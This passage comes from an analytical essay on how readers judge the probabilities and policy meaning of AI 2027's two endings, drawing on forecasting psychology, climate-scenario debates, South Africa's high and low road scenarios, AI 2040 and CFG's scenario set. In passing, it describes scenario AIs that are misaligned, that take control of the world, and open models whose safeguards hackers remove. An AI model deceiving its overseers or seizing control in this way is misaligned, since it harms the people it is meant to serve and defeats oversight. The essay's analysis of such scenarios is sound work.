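| Warmest day is a weekday | 56.8% | 66.9% | 0.47 |
| Applicant gets a job offer | 59.9% | 47.5% | 0.31 |

The average weight is about 0.2, or 0.3 if one uses medians. A weight of 0.4 is therefore possible but probably too high as a general figure. With a weight of 0.2, a reader who privately thinks 80 percent would say 74 percent after seeing two branches and 68 percent after five. This error is fairly small compared with the disagreements among the authors.

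The weights vary too much for anyone to apply one to AI 2027 with confidence. The job question had the second-largest weight, even though participants knew that 10 of 100 applicants would get offers and had read about the candidate. If only knowledge mattered, its weight should have been among the smallest. But the questions differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean test of whether knowledge reduces the weight.

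Ding and Feldman found no overall effect in the share-price question. But among people who answered it first, the averages were about 22 percent with the yes-or-no wording and 14 percent with the many-option wording. Only one of their two statistical tests met the stricter standard they had set for this check. Answering several similar questions may make people notice what they are doing, and a first-time reader of AI 2027 has not had that practice.

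The betting study also failed to replicate. About 21 percent took the risky option with the yes-or-no wording and 24 percent with the other wording, a small difference in the wrong direction. This was the only one of the four studies in which people made a choice instead of stating a number. Even if two branches change the odds that readers report, they may not change what readers do.

People who bet their own money provide better evidence of an effect on behaviour. Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets* reports signs of partition dependence in laboratory experiments, in markets used by traders at major financial institutions, and in records of 6.3 million racehorse starts between 1992 and 2001. Bettors overrated long shots more when fewer horses were running. A two-branch scenario is like a race with two horses, so readers may overrate the less likely branch.

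*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people gave lower and upper limits instead of a single number, and those limits also shifted with the number of options. So asking readers for a range may not solve the problem, even though it lets them admit that they don't know.

### Futures that neither ending shows

A reader's odds for the two endings also depend on how much probability the reader leaves for other outcomes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a 1978 experiment in which the same three researchers tested how well people allow for possibilities missing from a list. They gave students a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked how many of every 100 failures each one caused.

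The full diagram had six causes, including the battery, the fuel system and mischief, plus a line for all other problems. Some students saw a shorter version without the starting system, the ignition and mischief. They should have moved the share of those three causes to "all other problems", raising it from about 8 percent to 47 percent. They raised it only to 14 percent and gave most of the rest to the causes they could see. For example, the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 percent.

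A third group saw only the causes that the second group hadn't seen. Its members put "all other problems" at 23 percent when it should have been 61 percent.

The researchers repeated the test with car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Mechanics who saw the shorter diagram gave "all other problems" 22 percent instead of the 44 percent it should have received. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, because these mechanics restored about 41 percent of what was missing, compared with 16 percent for students who saw the same diagram, although there were only 16 mechanics in this group.

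Readers of AI 2027 could make the same mistake with futures it leaves out. Suppose courses other than its two endings deserve 40 percent of the probability, which is within the range that most of the AI 2040 authors' odds imply. If readers restored as much of the missing share as these students and mechanics did, they would give those other courses 6 to 16 percent and divide the rest between racing and slowing down.

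AI 2027 describes itself as "one of many possible futures," but that might not be enough to prevent this. Participants in the car experiment were also told that the main categories probably didn't cover every possibility, and they were even given a line for the other possibilities. AI 2027 has no such line where readers choose an ending at the vote.

In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail in the first place. The race ending shows only one route to catastrophe, so readers who don't think of war, misuse or a failed slowdown may similarly underestimate the total risk from AI, even if they overestimate the chance of the race ending itself.

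Psychologists disagree about why people neglect what a list leaves out. People may not think of it, may stretch the listed categories to cover it, or may trust whoever drew up the list to have included everything important. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) describes an experiment designed to separate these explanations. Fox and Clemen argue that partition dependence can't be fully explained by difficulty in thinking of missing causes, unclear categories and a wish to do what the experimenter seems to expect.

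The explanation based on trust is the most charitable to readers, because it is fairly reasonable to assume that skilled forecasters who wrote two endings chose the two most important ones. Readers who assume this will be mistaken about the slowdown ending, which Kokotajlo and colleagues chose because it was hopeful.

### Imagining an ending

AI 2027 describes its endings in detail for readers to picture, which can also affect how likely readers think those endings are. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), Carroll asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did.

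In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. Also asking students to explain the imagined event made no difference in either experiment. This suggests that picturing an outcome can make it seem more likely, even if the reader doesn't work out its causes.

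Imagining something repeatedly may strengthen the effect. In *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, participants rated future events they had imagined often as more detailed and more plausible than events they had imagined less often. The average plausibility scores were 2.93 and 2.60.

Reading both endings with equal care might leave the balance between them roughly unchanged. But the reader would give both endings more probability and unwritten futures less, which would add to the mistake in the car experiment. Someone who reads only one ending would probably overrate it. Both kinds of reader have seen the same two options at the vote, so their beliefs can't be predicted from the number of branches alone.

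These studies concern ordinary events such as elections and football games, and their findings may not apply to the end of the world. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) note that people believe more strongly in an imagined event if it fits what they know about their own lives. Hardly anyone has personal experience that would make a deal between two superintelligences seem natural. A reader might vividly picture every step of the race ending and still regard it as science fiction.

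*From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios*, published in August 2026, argues that unprecedented futures are harder to imagine than those resembling familiar stories, and that a causal sequence of events helps people think a future through. The month-by-month form of AI 2027 may partly overcome this difficulty. The paper also distinguishes how probable a future is from how readily people can use it in thinking and planning. Readers of AI 2027 might decide that both endings are worth preparing for without settling on odds for either. That would be sensible, but a survey that asked only for percentages would miss it.

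### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish scenarios without probabilities. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, released 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and deliberately gave no probabilities for them. The scenarios belonged to four families, each with its own story about population, technology and economic growth.

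The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 to presenting climate scenarios without probabilities. He had argued for probabilities while the work was under way, because people judging how serious the risk was would need them. He warned that if the experts gave none, users would have to supply their own. They might treat all the scenarios as equally likely, which is a judgement even if they don't intend it as one, or choose a few and ignore the rest. Schneider also showed that different ways of combining the scenarios with climate models gave quite different chances of passing a dangerous level of warming.

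Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, defended the decision in *Nature* later that year. They argued that scientists can estimate probabilities from repeated measurements of natural events, but that emissions in 2100 depend on choices societies have yet to make. The scenarios described what would follow from different developments. Assigning them probabilities, they argued, would replace uncertainty with expert opinion that looked more solid than it was.

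Both sides had a point, but their arguments apply differently to AI 2027. Grübler and Nakicenovic could say that they weren't making forecasts. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aim for predictive accuracy, and they publish subjective estimates of when AI will reach various milestones. If they can estimate when artificial general intelligence will arrive, it is hard to see why they couldn't also estimate how the story's ten-person vote would go.

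They have a better reason to be cautious about giving odds, which is that readers might influence the decision. If the published odds of a race were 80 percent, some company leaders might conclude that slowing down was hopeless, and others might take the figure as a warning and work harder to prevent a race. They said they weren't trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but a number could create one by accident. Leaving it out doesn't avoid the problem if readers make their own estimates, since those could also affect what they do.

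A detailed story also has almost no chance of coming true exactly as written. Probabilities make sense only for a broader group of futures, such as those in which the leading company keeps using an AI it has good reason to distrust. The writers would have to define that group before they could estimate its probability.

Some evidence supports Schneider's prediction about users. Emily Ho, David Budescu and colleagues wrote in a 2019 paper, *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, that users sometimes pick a small subset of scenarios or assume that all are equally likely. The team asked experts to compare ranges of emissions in 2100 two at a time, and worked out each expert's probabilities from the answers. The experts disagreed widely, but clearly didn't consider every part of the range equally likely.

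This shows that an equal split can be a poor guide to what experts believe. The researchers didn't vary the number of options to see whether the answers changed, so experts may still be prone to partition dependence.

Users of climate scenarios have also made the opposite mistake of treating one scenario as the default. In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained that experts, policymakers and the media had often presented a very high-emission scenario called RCP8.5 as "business as usual", although its creators had meant it to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. Readers could treat the race ending of AI 2027 the same way, especially because AI development continues at nearly full speed in it. A reader who thinks this ending will happen unless somebody intervenes might give it a probability well above 50 percent, regardless of how many branches there are.

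### Testing readers of AI 2027

No published experiment or survey seems to have measured what odds people give after reading AI 2027 or a similar AI scenario. The findings on weather questions and car repairs have therefore not been tested on a long story about superintelligence.

The published reactions are poor evidence of how the general public responds. Filan remembered that the authors favoured the race ending, and Max Harms finds only that ending realistic, so neither seems to have settled on even odds. But Filan hosts a podcast on AI safety and Harms wrote a detailed reply to the scenario, and people who know the subject that well are probably among those least affected by the number of branches. A member of the public who watches a summary video might react quite differently.

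Researchers could test this directly by giving all participants the same story up to the committee's vote, then randomly assigning them to read one, two or five endings. Half of each group would also see the authors' odds for each ending, which the researchers would first have to request. That makes six groups, and a seventh could stop reading at the vote to show what people believe before they see any ending.

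Everyone would then answer the same questions. Out of 100 worlds that reach this meeting, in how many does the committee vote to race, in how many does it vote to slow down, and in how many does something else happen? After each vote, in how many do people keep control of AI? Asking about the vote and the outcome separately would show whether readers treat each ending as the certain result of its choice. The "something else" answer would show how much probability they give to futures they haven't read about.

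Comparing the groups with two and five endings would also give an estimate of w. If the race is one branch in each set, the model predicts that the two averages will differ by w × (1/2 − 1/5), or 0.3w. A gap of 12 percentage points would imply a weight of 0.4.

Detecting the smaller gap would take a fairly large study. If answers vary about as much as they did in Ding and Feldman's replication, with a standard deviation of around 25 points, each group would need roughly 270 people to have an 80 percent chance of finding a 6-point difference. Six groups of that size would total about 1,600 people.

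An extra ending also gives readers new information. Someone who reads about a treaty for the first time and lowers their estimate of a race may be responding to that information rather than showing a bias. To separate the two effects, researchers could give two more groups the same five short endings, presented as five separate options to one group and under the headings "race" and "slowdown" to the other. Any difference between those groups would have to come from the arrangement.

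Five full endings would take much longer to read than one, and tired readers might answer carelessly or remember only the last. Short endings of equal length, in random order, would reduce this problem but would also remove much of the detail that makes AI 2027 persuasive. The researchers could test the short endings first and then repeat the comparison between one and two endings with the original text, which is the version people read.

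## Whether readers take the endings as policy options

Readers of AI 2027 may also use its two endings to decide what a government or company should do. The authors say the scenario isn't a recommendation, but one ending is plainly better than the other, and the website invites readers to choose between them.

### Two endings as a menu

When a waiter asks whether a customer would like soup or salad, the customer assumes that there are no other starters. The philosopher Paul Grice explained inferences like this in his essay "Logic and Conversation" (1975). He argued that listeners expect a speaker to cooperate, which includes being relevant and giving enough information. In one example, a driver has run out of petrol, and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The driver concludes that the garage is probably open, because otherwise the remark would be no use to him.

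Readers of AI 2027 may assume that the authors would have included any third option that mattered as much as the two it has. Since nearly everyone dies in one ending and most people live in comfort in the other, they may also conclude that the authors want them to support whatever leads to the second.

The website's design encourages readers to take the endings as policy options. Under "Choose Your Ending", the race has a red button and the slowdown a green one. Readers click at the point in the story when the committee votes, so the choice feels a little like voting, even though they are only choosing which page to open and can go back and read the other. The site doesn't ask which way they expect the committee to go, as it would if it were meant only to collect forecasts.

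It is natural to look for advice in the endings of AI 2027, because some of its readers might help to make a decision like the committee's, and its lead author had left OpenAI over concerns about safety. Readers don't always treat alternative endings as options. John Fowles gave his novel *The French Lieutenant's Woman* more than one ending, and few people read them as advice.

Grice also held that speakers can cancel what they seem to imply. The passer-by could add that the garage is probably closed. AI 2027 tries to do the same with its disclaimer, which is a reasonable way to prevent readers from taking the endings as a menu of policy options. The disclaimer works only if readers notice it, understand how much it covers and remember it when they think about policy.

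### What the authors endorse

Kokotajlo and colleagues say that AI 2027 isn't a recommendation, but also that slowing down is better than racing. These statements are compatible. A doctor can think surgery is better than no treatment and still recommend neither, because she would rather prescribe a drug.

To follow both statements, readers have to separate the vote from everything after it. The authors say they endorse some of the choices in the story, but the vote is the only example they give. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain also brings in outside researchers, the President gives it computing power from its rivals, and the United States races China for victory. Readers have to guess which of these the authors support.

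AI 2040 later partly answered this question with Plan A, in which dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The merger in the slowdown ending does nearly the opposite, concentrating computing power in one company, so anyone who had taken it as advice would have learned the wrong lesson.

Kokotajlo and colleagues' other statements don't settle the matter either. In a footnote, they write that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!" Taken literally, this covers both endings, although they describe the slowdown as more hopeful. In *What you can do about AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project mentions only the race ending, asks how people can avoid it, and suggests ways to improve humanity's chances. That is a sensible response to a frightening forecast, but it could leave readers thinking the slowdown ending is the goal.

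Readers of the appendix that comes before the vote learn both that the scenario isn't a recommendation and that the authors prefer one of the two choices. But people can easily skip the appendix, and those who read only the front page see only that the scenario isn't a recommendation.

### How readers responded

In his response to AI 2027, Sergey summarized its two endings as abundance and democracy if people do what the authors think is right, and everyone dying if they don't. He predicted that most people would "ignore the disclaimers" and treat the scenario as a serious policy endorsement.

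In an online discussion, another reader quoted a disclaimer back to the authors and asked for a second good ending, based on actions they do recommend. The reader wanted alignment to be as hard in this ending as in the race ending, with company executives and policymakers steering towards a better result.

One of the authors replied that the team had tried to write something close to this. In that version, the leading American and Chinese projects both stop after finding clear evidence of misalignment. The two countries sign a treaty to pause and enforce it by controlling computing power, and researchers take 1 to 20 years, or longer, to solve alignment. Many groups help govern the project, and a large part of humanity has some say in what the final AI is for. This is probably the safer ending that Lifland said the team couldn't make realistic.

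The reader then suggested that the disclaimer point to this summary as what the authors would actually recommend. That would probably have helped, because people give up a conclusion more easily when they have something to replace it. In a 1994 experiment, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people reports about a warehouse fire. Early reports mentioned flammable materials in a cupboard, and a later one said the cupboard had been empty. Many people still blamed the materials, but they did so less when the reports also included evidence of arson. Until AI 2040 came out, readers of AI 2027 knew that the slowdown ending wasn't the authors' plan, but had no comparable story showing what was.

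Some people treated the slowdown ending as a goal. One reader who accepted the scenario's premises suggested that ordinary people invest in the chip company Nvidia, move to the United States, and publicise AI 2027 so that politicians would push for the slowdown. The narrator of a summary video told viewers that the scenario predicts human extinction unless people make different choices. Someone who knows AI 2027 only from that video would think it was a warning that included advice.

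One writer on AI policy called AI 2027 an advocacy document, whatever its authors say. The writer thought the red and green buttons push readers towards wanting the White House to centralise computing power and bring in outside oversight, and that the story is concrete enough for officials to imagine doing so. The writer did not object to this and wanted AI safety researchers to produce more such documents.

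A critic of AI 2027 agreed that many people had taken it as a recommendation, but thought they had learned from it to fear losing to China more than building unsafe AI. The Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings and the American AI is aligned in one, so the ending with safe AI is also the one in which the United States wins. The critic blamed the thriller-like treatment of the arms race for the lesson readers took, and cited Vice President JD Vance, who had read AI 2027 but doubted that the United States could pause because China might not.

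Others in the discussion disagreed. One pointed to the authors' statement that they weren't mixing prediction with recommendation, and argued that whether the first superintelligence is aligned matters more than who builds it. Another thought the Vice President's willingness even to consider a pause was a great success for a single piece of writing. American officials had wanted to beat China in new technologies for more than a decade, so Vance hardly needed to get that idea from AI 2027.

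The slowdown ending gives some support to both slowing down and racing, because OpenBrain slows down in October but the President is racing China for victory by February. Readers may remember whichever part fits what they already believed.

These reactions show that people have read the same ending as a goal, an unfinished answer and an argument for beating China. We can't tell from them how common each reading is, because people who post long comments about a scenario aren't typical readers. Vance's answer is also weak evidence of how AI 2027 affected his views, since nobody knows what he would have said without reading it.

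Sergey had noticed the disclaimers himself, and his prediction was about other people. In 1983, the sociologist W. Phillips Davison described people's tendency to think that the media influence others more than themselves, which he called the third-person effect. Most readers may follow disclaimers better than Sergey expected.

### South Africa's high road and low road

The two endings of AI 2027 resemble an earlier pair of scenarios that their creators did present as a choice. In 1986, Clem Sunter, an executive at the mining company Anglo American, began telling South Africans that their country could take a high road or a low road. South Africa was still under apartheid, a system of white rule and legal racial segregation, and the government had declared a state of emergency.

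On the high road, South Africans would negotiate a new political system, and the country would face few foreign sanctions and have a small government and decentralised power. On the low road, sanctions and central control would increase until the country became a wasteland. *Scenarios of change in South Africa* (Galer, 2004) puts economic growth at nearly 10 percent a year by the mid-1990s on the high road and describes stagnation on the low road.

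Galer, a former scenario planner in industry, points out that a company's scenarios usually describe conditions it can't control, and the company then works out separate options for coping with them. But a country can help bring about one of its own scenarios, so Sunter's roads were both possible futures and options. The slowdown ending of AI 2027 can also be both. It is a forecast for most readers, who have no vote on whether to slow down, but it could be an option for an official or the head of an AI company.

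Sunter openly argued for the high road. He thought fear of the low road wouldn't be enough to make people risk the unknown, so he added a "common vision" they could support, asking them to put the nation above their own group and negotiate with everyone who was willing. Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately left anything like this out of AI 2027.

Sunter and his team gave about 230 talks on his scenarios to between 25,000 and 30,000 people, and his 1987 book, *The World and South Africa in the 1990s*, sold more than 80,000 copies. Ilbury's *Beyond the State* describes how the scenarios spread. The morning after Sunter's first public talk, at a conference in Durban, more than twenty companies asked for briefings. He also spoke to the Afrikaner Broederbond, a secret society at the centre of the apartheid establishment. Exiled leaders of the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation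 movement, watched a video of his talk, and Nelson Mandela, still a prisoner, discussed the scenarios with him over lunch.

Accounts differ about who heard an important talk Sunter gave in November 1986. Ilbury says he briefed President P. W. Botha and his cabinet, while Galer says he spoke to senior ANC politicians. The cabinet seems more likely, because the ANC was illegal in South Africa at the time.

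The best evidence of an effect comes from Roelf Meyer, who was deputy minister of law and order in 1986 and later negotiated with the ANC for the government. He told Ilbury that Sunter's message "helped tremendously to redirect the mindset of government" and was among the most important reasons he changed his own mind. But Meyer was recalling events from almost forty years earlier, and Ilbury, who has written a book with Sunter, relies mainly on interviews with Meyer and Sunter.

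In the Brenthurst Foundation's *South Africa 2035* (2023), a former politician from the then-governing National Party writes that the scenarios "played no small role" in the party's decision to take the high road. This is probably Meyer again rather than a second witness, because the writer represents the In Transformation Initiative, which Meyer helped to found.

Sunter has always said that his scenarios didn't trigger the transition. The government was also facing sanctions, debt, strikes and violent unrest, and it might well have negotiated even if nobody had heard of the two roads. Galer leaves open whether the scenarios triggered it. He notes that two financial companies, Nedcor and Old Mutual, later presented another pair of scenarios to more than 45,000 people, but these seem to be less well known. A large audience and a choice between two futures are not enough to make scenarios memorable.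 Ilbury thinks Sunter's worked because they were simple, used the image of a road and gave listeners a decision to make.

Pierre Wack, who developed scenario planning at Shell and advised Anglo American, proposed testing scenarios by asking what they left out and whether they led to action. In *Social Contract Scenarios*, Bond applies this test to the business scenarios that came after Sunter's. He argues that these scenarios didn't adequately cover problems such as money leaving the country, the loss of many more jobs, and an economy that produced too many luxury goods and too few basic ones.

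Sunter's scenarios faced similar criticism. The economist Sampie Terreblanche, whom Galer quotes, thought big companies used scenarios of this kind to promote a business-friendly economy after apartheid and to warn a future democratic government against rapid increases in social spending. The high road included both negotiation and small government, so the scenarios offered no option for people who wanted democracy and a large redistribution of wealth.

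Events didn't follow either road closely. The high road required few sanctions, but the United States imposed heavy ones in 1986, and formal talks began in 1990 anyway. After the settlement, the economy grew roughly 3 or 4 percent a year in the mid-1990s, far below the high road's 10 percent. People who chose the high road for its growth would have been disappointed, though negotiation may still have been the right choice.

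The slowdown ending also combines decisions that people could make separately. A government could slow AI development without merging rival companies' computing power or racing China afterwards, but neither ending of AI 2027 shows what would happen if it did.

Still, Meyer's account suggests a good defence of the two-branch form. He says Sunter's talk helped officials see that they had an alternative to carrying on as before. Reading AI 2027 may similarly lead an official who thinks a race with China is inevitable to consider slowing down. That would be useful even if the slowdown ending includes details that nobody should copy.

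### Whether labels change what readers believe

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people treat a forecast differently when its authors say it isn't a recommendation. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed the label on a story.

Appel and Maleckar, in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, gave 186 British adults one of two short stories. One was about a psychiatric patient who kills a child at a shopping mall, and the other didn't involve psychiatric patients or crime. The researchers introduced the murder story as non-fiction, fiction or a fake, meaning an invented story that its author had presented as true. They repeated the label in bold capitals. Afterwards, everyone answered questions, on a scale from 1 to 7, about how dangerous psychiatric patients are.

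| Story and label | Average belief that patients are dangerous | Difference from unrelated story |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated story | 3.90 | |
| Murder story, as non-fiction | 4.79 | 0.89 |
| Murder story, as fiction | 4.94 | 1.04 |
| Murder story, as a fake | 4.46 | 0.56 |

The story made people think patients were more dangerous whether it was labelled non-fiction, fiction or fake. The effect was about a third smaller with the fake label than with the non-fiction label, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. People seem to understand what the labels mean. In a separate survey, Appel and Maleckar asked 135 students how trustworthy they expected each kind of story to be, and the average ratings were 4.15 out of 5 for news, 2.71 for fiction and 1.70 for fakes.

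Labelling the story as fake rather than non-fiction made it clearly less persuasive to people who enjoy thinking hard, and made less difference to others. Many readers who work through the appendices of AI 2027 probably enjoy thinking hard, so its disclaimers may work better for them than for people who skim it.

Another experiment tested whether readers resist a story more when they know its author wants to persuade them. Researchers gave 171 students four 600-word stories about immigration, abortion, health care and the death penalty, and labelled some versions as opinion pieces or as fiction "with a stance". Attitudes moved by about 6 points on a 100-point scale towards the position in each story, and the labels made no detectable difference. But the labels only raised students' average rating of how persuasive the stories were meant to be from 5.3 to 5.7 out of 7, so more noticeable ones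 might have had a larger effect.

A disclaimer at the end of a story may come too late to stop the story from changing readers' attitudes. In an experiment with 160 people, researchers told some readers of a supposedly true story afterward that it was inaccurate, because of either a mistake or deception. The story changed attitudes in every group, including those who learned it was wrong. AI 2027 also puts its reminder after the story, at the end of the slowdown ending.

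The evidence on how long these effects last is mixed. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, gave 81 people either a control story or a fictional one that contained false statements about the real world. The false statements influenced beliefs more after two weeks than right after reading, possibly because people remember a claim for longer than their reason to doubt it. But in the study of 171 students, when 116 of them answered again two days later, the effect on their attitudes had fallen from about 5.6 points to 3.6.

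None of these labels serves quite the same purpose as the disclaimers in AI 2027. The labels concern whether a story is true or meant to persuade, and someone could believe every event in the slowdown ending without wanting a government to copy it. It also isn't always a failure if the story influences readers, because the authors want them to think that slowing down is better than racing.

Researchers could test the disclaimers by giving people the slowdown ending with no disclaimer, with the original one, or with one that briefly describes what the authors would prefer. They would then ask readers which actions the authors recommend and, separately, which actions they support themselves. The first answer would show whether readers understood the disclaimer, and the second whether it changed what they wanted.

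### Recommendation and prediction in AI 2040

AI 2040 accepts that readers will look for policy options. It compares five plans and recommends one. On the front page, the AI Futures Project calls Plan A "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but says that the effects it depicts are predictions.

This is a clear rule, but it can be hard to apply to particular events:

| Event in AI 2040 | A reasonable way to read it |
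|---|---|
| The United States and China agree to slow down | Recommendation |
| They agree in 2029 | Neither, because the authors want a deal sooner and think one is unlikely |
| Companies make all their AI research public | Recommendation |
| Dozens of companies catch up with the leaders | Both an aim of the plan and a predicted effect |
| Only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s | Mainly a prediction of what the plan would lead to |

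Even the employment figure depends partly on policy, because governments in Plan A limit how quickly companies can add robots and computing power. Governments also carry out the plan imperfectly, and it succeeds "only in the nick of time". Some mistakes are included to make the story believable, so a reader can't assume that every government action is a recommendation.

Readers have had mixed success in telling forecasts from recommendations. Richard Ngo and many others had trouble, but 80,000 Hours correctly introduced AI 2040 as what the team behind it thinks should happen, then described its economic effects as consequences of the slowdown. At least one business analyst explained at length that AI 2040 was a policy proposal written as a future history.

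People who see only a link to AI 2040 get less help telling the forecast from the recommendation. The AI Futures Project's preview text calls it "A detailed forecast and recommendation" without identifying which parts are which.

The 2040 in the title is the year superintelligence arrives if the deal works, but readers could also mistake it for a forecast, because the authors named AI 2027 after the year they thought most likely for artificial general intelligence. The AI Futures Project thinks companies will probably build AI that is smarter than humans within 1 to 10 years, so readers who make this mistake may think there is plenty of time to prepare.

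Larsen's supplement separates recommendations from predictions, which should help readers who know they are confused. But it is on another page, and readers who haven't noticed their confusion have little reason to open it.

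## Scenario sets with more branches or stated odds

Several writers have avoided some of the problems with two-ending AI scenarios, mostly by adding branches or giving the odds of each one. AI 2040 does both. Other scenario sets add endings without odds, or keep two futures but separate them differently.

### AI 2040's five exits

AI 2040 still has a single fork, but it comes in 2029 and leads to five plans. According to the AI education company SmarterX, the 2028 presidential candidates in the story have these plans to consider. AI 2040 therefore presents the choice as a question of national policy, before anyone has built an AI like Agent-4, whereas in AI 2027 the choice comes at an emergency meeting about Agent-4, which already exists.

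Treaties, sabotage and a complete halt each have their own branch here, while AI 2027 treats them as side issues. The supplement on comparing plans gives how likely each plan is and, separately, how likely it is to succeed, so readers can see that the authors recommend a plan they consider unlikely and don't think any plan is certain to work. The list of odds includes an "Other" line, which the vote in AI 2027 lacks.

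AI 2040 still depends on one American decision. Plan A needs the United States to offer a deal and China to accept it. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that the team thinks China plausibly would accept, because it has similar worries about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. But the scenario has no branch in which China refuses, and the odds for Plan A combine the two countries' choices.

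That matters to anyone trying to make the deal happen, because the published odds don't show whether persuading the United States or China would help more. If Plan A has a 10 percent chance, that could mean a 20 percent chance that the United States seeks a deal and a 50 percent chance that China then agrees. Raising the American figure by 10 points would add 5 points to the chance of a deal, while raising the Chinese figure by 10 would add only 2. If the two figures were the other way round, Plan A would still have a 10 percent chance, but persuading China would be the better use of effort.

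All five plans also respond to the same forecast, in which AI would soon far surpass people if nobody intervened. Alexander concedes that if the world is only on course for some impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the choice hardly matters. Because the branches represent different policies, they can't show readers the downsides of each policy if the forecast were wrong.

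### Slowing AI by limiting computing power

Some critics share Plan A's aim but would slow AI down differently. Plan A holds back software, meaning algorithms and training methods, while the world keeps building chips. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that this makes the deal's collapse much more dangerous. Total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The explosion would therefore run 25 times faster if the deal collapsed in 2033 and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040.

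Taken literally, the estimate implies that a takeoff that would otherwise last a year would last about two weeks after a collapse in 2033 and 15 hours after one in 2040. The second figure extrapolates too far from a rough estimate to be useful for planning. In his blog post about further work, Larsen gives a similar estimate, a factor of six with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8, which would make a takeoff in 2033 between 12 and 64 times faster and leave governments about a month at most.

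Larsen accepts that a version of Plan A could address this by limiting computing power instead of algorithms, and thinks that version would be easier to enforce. One critic who prefers this approach believes that heavily restricting the chip supply could by itself gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

Limiting computing power has a drawback too. The AI 2040 team expects inspectors to find about 98.5 percent of existing chips, so a country might hide the other 1.5 percent. If legal computing power grew 100-fold and the hidden stock didn't, the hidden share would fall to about 0.015 percent. Under a strict cap it would stay at 1.5 percent, and a secret project would be a more serious competitor. Choosing between the two versions means weighing a faster takeoff if the deal fails against a stronger secret project while the deal lasts. AI 2040 includes a full story for only one of the two versions.

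Larsen would also like to see scenarios in which countries limit their stocks of AI chips, as they have limited weapons, or in which a single international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, develops the most advanced AI. In another variant, the United States regulates its own companies first. Other countries might then do the same without a treaty, and if they didn't, the United States would move to Plan A. This variant would be hard to add to AI 2040 as a sixth exit because it needs another fork after the first.

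### How CFG built its ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published five scenarios in July 2025, each with two endings. It organises them by whether AI research by AIs makes progress fast or progress stays gradual, and by whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop advanced AI.

The two variables are a simplification for readers. In its account of the method, CFG describes a longer process, which ran from August 2024 to April 2025:

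1. The team listed 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI.
2. It kept nine that were reasonably independent of one another. It dropped public backlash, for example, because a backlash would matter mainly by making a treaty or a halt in progress more likely, and job losses because they would depend largely on how capable AI became.
3. It turned each factor into a yes-or-no question with a definite threshold. "Automated AI R&D" means that AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times faster, and a "clear front-runner" is at least a year ahead of its competitors.
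4. It considered every combination of answers, of which there are 2⁹, or 512.
5. It discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten stories.
6. It wrote the stories year by year and revised them with the help of 20 outside experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland.

This is a good way to find futures that a writer working forward from the present might miss. Only one ending, in which people lose control of AI, clearly resembles an ending of AI 2027.

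| CFG scenario | Its two endings |
|---|---|
| Plateau | AI stalls and becomes a useful everyday tool, or criminals exploit freely available models |
| Big AI | AI agents drive growth but neglect workers and ethics, or a few firms become too powerful for governments to challenge |
| Diplomacy | After a major AI incident, development continues under licence, or an unstable pause gives way to competition |
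| Arms Race | China invades Taiwan and war follows, or the great powers settle into a long standoff |
| Take-off | AIs take control, or development spreads among many competing developers |

The method still depends heavily on judgement. CFG gives four examples of combinations it discarded. Applied as rules, these four alone would cut the 512 combinations to 210. One rule, which seems fair, excludes an arms race without automated AI research because governments probably wouldn't treat AI as a top security priority in that case.

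Another rule excludes worlds where anyone can download powerful open models but nobody misuses them on a large scale. CFG says it excluded this outcome "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy. A reader who took the ten endings as a survey of what could happen would therefore miss a hopeful future.

A third rule excludes scenarios with a clear front-runner when the American lead over China is under a year, unless there is a treaty. CFG reasons that a company can't be a year ahead of everyone if China is less than a year behind. But its definition of a narrow American lead includes a negative lead. If a Chinese company were two years ahead, there would be a clear front-runner and the American lead would be under a year, so the rule would exclude that scenario too. The rule can therefore remove a Chinese lead even from a set that starts with every combination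 of answers. AI 2027 also leaves out a Chinese lead.

### Branching on an event instead of a decision

Some of CFG's endings don't depend on a choice. In the Plateau scenario, a fictional company called FrontierAI trains a model in 2027 with five times more computing power than any public model. In the "bright winter" ending, the model is only a little better. Investors leave, but people keep using AI for coding, medicine and research, and have time to adapt.

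In the other ending, "decentralised mayhem", the training run succeeds. Four months later, a competitor releases a similarly capable model that anyone can download. By December 2027, outsiders have removed its safeguards, and hackers use the uncensored versions to attack shops, delivery networks and local governments.

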